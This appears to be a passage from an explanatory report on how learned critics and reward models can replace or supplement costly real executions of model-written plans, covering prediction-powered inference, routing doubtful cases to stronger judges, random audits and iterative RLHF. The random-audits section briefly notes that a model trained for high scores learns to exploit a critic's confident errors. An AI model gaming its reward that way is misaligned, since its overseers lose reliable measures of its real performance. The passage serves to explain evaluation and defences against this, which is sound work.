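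*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses real outcomes to update the critic throughout training. The critic judges each step of an agent's attempt three times, giving +1 for progress or −1 for a mistake. The step's reward is the outcome of the whole attempt, +1 for success or −1 for failure, plus the average of the three judgements. The critic also learns from this total, receiving a higher reward when its judgement agrees with the total.

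On tasks that involve operating a computer, the agent succeeded 40.4% of the time before training, 48.3% after training with a fixed critic and 49.6% when the critic learned as well. Adjusting task difficulty during training raised this to 52.1%. The researchers then used the improved critic as the only source of reward in a new training run. The agent did better than one trained only on real outcomes, though the critic had already learned from many such outcomes.

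This success is surprising because the improved critic predicted the outcome correctly only 60.4% of the time. One advantage of the critic is that it gives feedback on every step, while the outcome gives a single result for the whole attempt. Wang and colleagues also prove that averaging m judgements can make a weak critic reliable. If each judgement is right with probability 0.6 for both good and bad attempts, their formula guarantees that the average ranks a successful attempt above a failed one at least 63% of the time for m = 100, and over 99% for m = 500. For m = 3, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The proof also assumes that errors are independent, and averaging will not remove a mistake the critic makes every time.

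Ye and Benton went furthest in training a model without results from carrying out its plans. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for research proposals on AI alignment, and used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert to judge the plans. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the plans' scores by 18 points out of 100. Training with a critic built on Haiku produced the same gain with about a tenth as many expert judgements. The critic learned from 3,000 written assessments at the start and 1,500 new ones after every 250 training steps, which kept it accurate as the plans changed.

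Nobody ran any of these experiments. The expert was a language model that had only read the plans, so the 18 points measure how much better the plans looked to that model. Reviewers' expectations predicted results only weakly in the study by Si and colleagues, so the improved plans may not lead to more successful experiments.

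## How many real executions a critic can save

A critic can be useful even if it replaces only some executions. For example, it saves 350 executions if it lets developers reach the same conclusion with 650 instead of 1,000. The number saved depends on the critic's accuracy and on whether developers want to measure how often a model's plans succeed or to choose between particular plans.

### Correcting the critic's average

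Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model's plans succeed. Executing a few hundred plans gives an honest but imprecise answer. Scoring 100,000 plans with a critic gives a precise answer that may be wrong, because the critic may be too optimistic. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. The critic scores N plans that nobody executes and n plans that people do execute, and the executed plans show how far its forecasts are off on average:

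estimate = average forecast for the N plans − average of (forecast − result) for the n plans.

If f is the forecast and Y is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), the variance of this estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n.

The first term is close to zero when the critic scores very many plans. With executions alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n, so the critic helps if its errors vary less than the results do.

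For example, suppose the critic predicts success for 70% of 100,000 plans. People carry out 400 other plans. The critic predicts that 272 of these will succeed, but only 232 do, because it approved 60 that failed and rejected 20 that worked. Its predicted success rate is therefore 10 percentage points too high on these 400 plans, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. The 95% interval is ±4.3 points, compared with ±4.8 using the 400 executions alone.

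A poor critic can make this estimate worse than ignoring the critic. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem with a weight λ:

estimate = average result + λ × (average forecast for the N plans − average forecast for the n plans).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the critic. The best weight can be estimated from the same data, and with large samples the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on executions alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 59.2% with an interval of ±3.9 points. Without the critic, the same precision would take about 610 executions instead of 400.

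### From accuracy to executions saved

The saving follows from the correlation ρ between forecasts and results.

1. If the critic can score unlimited plans for free, the variance of the weighted estimate is [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)]/n.
2. This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f).
3. Putting that weight into the formula leaves Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)/n.
4. With the critic, n executions are therefore as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) without it, and the share of executions saved is ρ².

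When half of the results are successes and the critic is equally likely to be wrong about successes and failures, a critic with accuracy a has a correlation of 2a − 1 between its forecasts and the results. If success counts as +1 and failure as −1, the product of forecast and result is +1 when the critic is right and −1 when it is wrong. The correlation is the average of this product, which is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1.

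| Critic's accuracy | Correlation | Executions saved with the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 7% | None (48% more needed) |
| 79.4% | 0.59 | 35% | 18% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% | 80% |

The top row corresponds to the best result in Planorama, the middle row to ForeCritic on all its test pairs, and the bottom row to the pairs on which ForeCritic was most confident. All three are accuracies at picking the better of two candidates, so they apply to measuring how often a new model's plan beats an old model's. Each "execution" in that measurement is a full test of one pair.

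A critic saves more real executions when it forecasts probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Lee and colleagues report that ForeCritic was at least 70% confident on 72.2% of its pairs and right on 86.8% of those. Sorting the pairs into three levels of confidence, with cut-offs at 70% and 90%, raises the share of executions saved from 35% to about 43%.

### Why the saving is often smaller

High accuracy does not guarantee savings when successes are common. If 90% of plans succeed and a critic approves 90% of plans at random, it will be right 82% of the time and have no bias on average, but its forecasts will be unrelated to the results. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a critic with any accuracy below 100% may save no executions. They also prove that for yes-or-no scores, no other unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate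 unless it models how results depend on the request or chooses the cases to execute more cleverly.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is about judges that are no better at judging than the model is at the task. If a model succeeds on 85% of requests and the judge is right about its answers 80% of the time, the judge can save at most half of the real labels, however many answers it scores. In tests with leading language models of the time as judges, the possible saving stayed below half except when they judged a much weaker model. Dorner and colleagues add that in earlier studies the method rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%, equivalent to saving a third of the labels. A critic can save more where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where developers have plenty of results to train it on.

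Chance also limits the saving when people carry out the plans. Suppose half of a model's plans succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Even a critic that predicted each plan's exact chance of success would save only 5% of the executions, because luck and individual slips cause most of the variation in results. The saving is larger when requests differ more in difficulty. If half the requests have a 90% success rate and half have a 30% rate, a critic that identifies the hard ones saves about 38%. Such a critic reduces the number of executions needed to estimate the average success rate, even though it may be useless for choosing between two plans for the same request.

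The method also requires the executed plans to be a random sample of the same kind of plans that the critic scores. The critic must not have been trained on those executions, because its errors on them would look too small. A team with few executions might have to use the same ones for training and for correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version of the method for this case, which gives more precise estimates than setting aside part of the data for training.

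Developers also need to measure the critic's error again for each new model. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in which one classifier judges several better ones. Each of these is right on every question the judge gets right, so its additional correct answers are all on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those answers as mistakes and therefore ranks the classifiers in reverse order of accuracy. In a more realistic test, answers from Llama-3-70B served as the answer key for ten leading models on a multiple-choice exam. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was far from the correct one.

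### What a critic is worth when choosing a plan

Correcting an average does not change the ranking of the plans, so it does not help anyone choose between them. A more useful measure for that choice is how many people would have to try each plan to identify the better one as reliably as the critic does.

If one plan works for 80% of people and another for 60%, trying each on one person identifies the better plan 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A critic with 63% accuracy on such pairs is therefore as accurate as trying each plan on between one and two people. Matching a critic with 79% accuracy would take about seven people per plan, and matching one with 95% accuracy would take about 27. A moderately accurate critic can therefore replace a useful number of executions, provided it is as accurate on plans for people as ForeCritic is on programs.

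Execution is worth its price when the expected loss from a wrong choice is greater. If the critic is right with probability c, choosing the worse plan costs L and a test costs k, the rule is to test when

(1 − c) × L > k.

Trying two plans on 30 people each would cost about $55 at Planorama's rate. In the example above, a test of this size favors the worse plan 4% of the time. If a critic is 80% sure which plan is better, relying on the test instead would reduce a developer's chance of error from 20% to 4%. The test is therefore worthwhile if a wrong choice would cost more than about $340. If each failure costs a user $1, choosing the worse plan loses an average of 20 cents per user. The test then pays for itself if about 1,700 people will use the plan, but not if one person will use it once.

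If the critic is already 95% sure, the same test hardly improves the choice, and the threshold rises to over $5,000. Even when the critic is unsure, hours of execution can add little accuracy. ForeCritic was right about 70% of the time on the pairs where it was less than 90% confident, while validation scores from real runs identified the better program in 72% of all pairs.

### Sending doubtful cases to a better judge

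A developer can apply this rule through routing, which means accepting the critic's verdict when its confidence is high and gathering better evidence when it is low. With ForeCritic, a confidence threshold of 70% would send 28% of pairs to execution and leave wrong verdicts on about 10% of all pairs. A threshold of 90% would send 62% to execution and leave wrong verdicts on about 2%.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested routing between two models. A small reward model compared pairs of answers and estimated how unfamiliar each pair was, given its training data. It sent the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The researchers chose pairs by unfamiliarity rather than by how close the comparison was, because a comparison can be close when people disagree about the answers, and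 a stronger judge cannot settle that disagreement.

The table shows accuracy on two standard tests of reward models. In the middle rows, the larger model judged 42.5% of the pairs on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench.

| Who judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Larger model judges randomly chosen pairs | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| Larger model judges the most unfamiliar pairs | 91.6% | 81.9% |
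| Larger model judges all pairs | 92.3% | 88.1% |

Routing pairs by unfamiliarity achieved 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench, with fewer than half the calls. These calls took somewhat longer than randomly chosen ones because unfamiliar pairs were also harder.

The benefit was smaller in training. On Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended requests, a language model trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending about 18% of the training comparisons to the larger judge raised this to 28.5% when they were chosen at random and 29.8% when they were chosen for unfamiliarity. Luck may explain part of these small differences. The larger judge only read the answers, so the study does not show how well routing to real executions would work. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people as a next step.

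### Random audits

Routing misses the critic's confident errors, because nobody checks those verdicts. A model trained to get high scores learns to exploit these errors. Developers therefore also need to execute a random sample of the plans on which the critic is confident.

If a computer can settle each case, 100 audits are enough to detect a large change in the critic's error rate. Suppose the critic is normally wrong on 5% of its confident verdicts, and the developer investigates after finding ten or more errors in 100 audits. If the error rate is still 5%, the developer will get a false alarm about 3% of the time. If it has risen to 15%, the developer will detect the change about 94% of the time.

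Audits in which people carry out the plans need many more cases because the results are noisier. With seven people per plan and success rates of 80% and 60%, each audit identifies the better plan only 79% of the time. A critic that is wrong on 5% of pairs will then appear to be wrong on 24%, and one that is wrong on 15% will appear to be wrong on 30%. Telling these two critics apart as reliably as before takes about 700 pairs, or 9,800 executions. At Planorama's rate, each check would cost about $9,000.

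The audits can also supply the executions for prediction-powered inference, but the cases routed to execution can't simply be added to them. Those cases are unusually difficult for the critic, so its average error on them is a poor estimate of its error on the rest. A developer using both has to weight each result according to how likely that case was to be executed.

### Updating the critic during training

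Developers can use new results to improve the critic as well as check it. In ordinary RLHF, they train the reward model only once, but in iterative RLHF they keep updating it with comparisons of the current model's answers. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), developers have used the iterative approach for Claude and Llama models.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much feedback frequent updates can save. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, updating both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. The reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, which helped determine which two answers to compare next. Earlier methods of this kind often improved at first and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive amount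 to every training signal.

One method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Its developers also expect one million comparisons to match one billion, but this thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. The comparisons came from a larger reward model that simulated human choices. People's choices may be less consistent, and the results of carrying out plans are noisier still.

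If the tenfold saving carried over to executions, it would cut the cost from about $2.5 million for 200,000 comparisons to about $255,000 for 20,000. This assumes Planorama's rate and seven people trying each plan in a pair, which comes to 280,000 executions for the smaller number of comparisons. Time may be a greater obstacle than money. Updating after every 64 comparisons means about 310 rounds, each of which has to wait for people to finish. That would take 13 days if each round lasted an hour, but six years if each lasted a week. Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds, but the critic would be more out of date when new results arrived.

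### Which executions developers can afford

Cost is a weak reason to avoid executing plans for short tasks. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on all of Planorama, or 91 cents per execution. The table compares this with the two-hour programming tasks in METR's trial, at $150 an hour, and the research ideas that experts carried out. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 executions without a critic, or 251 with a critic that saves 35% of them.

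| Task | Cost per execution | 384 executions | 251 executions | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute question | $0.91 | $350 | $230 | $120 |
| Two-hour programming task | $300 | $115,000 | $75,000 | $40,000 |
| Research idea | $2,900 | $1.1 million | $730,000 | $390,000 |

A critic saves the most money on long tasks, but it is also hardest to train for them. ForeCritic's data came from 895 executed programs. Getting 895 results would cost about $800 for Planorama's questions and $2.6 million for research ideas.

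Developers can execute many plans when a task takes minutes, a mistake does no lasting harm, and many people can attempt the same task. Examples are arithmetic, looking up facts, finding a setting in a program, understanding a lesson well enough to pass a short quiz, and repairing a small piece of code. For these tasks, the main use of a critic is to avoid executing every plan a model writes during training.

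Tasks that take hours, such as assembling furniture or writing a larger program, fall in between. Developers can run a few hundred executions to measure progress and audit a critic, but they probably can't run one for every training example.

Plans for medical treatment, a lawsuit, a house purchase or a year-long project are hard to test by carrying them out. A patient cannot go back and try a different treatment from the same starting point, a bad plan can cause lasting harm, and the result may arrive after developers have replaced the model that wrote the plan. Clinical trials compare a few treatments in hundreds of patients, but they don't test every plan a model might write for one patient.

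A critic would be most valuable here, but also hardest to verify. With a critic that is 95% accurate, ten real results would be as informative as about 53 without it. But ten results are too few to establish that accuracy, because a critic that is right only 75% of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. Developers can still test parts of such a plan, for example by checking whether people understand a medication schedule well enough to fill a pill box correctly. That test would show whether the schedule is confusing, but not whether the medicine works.
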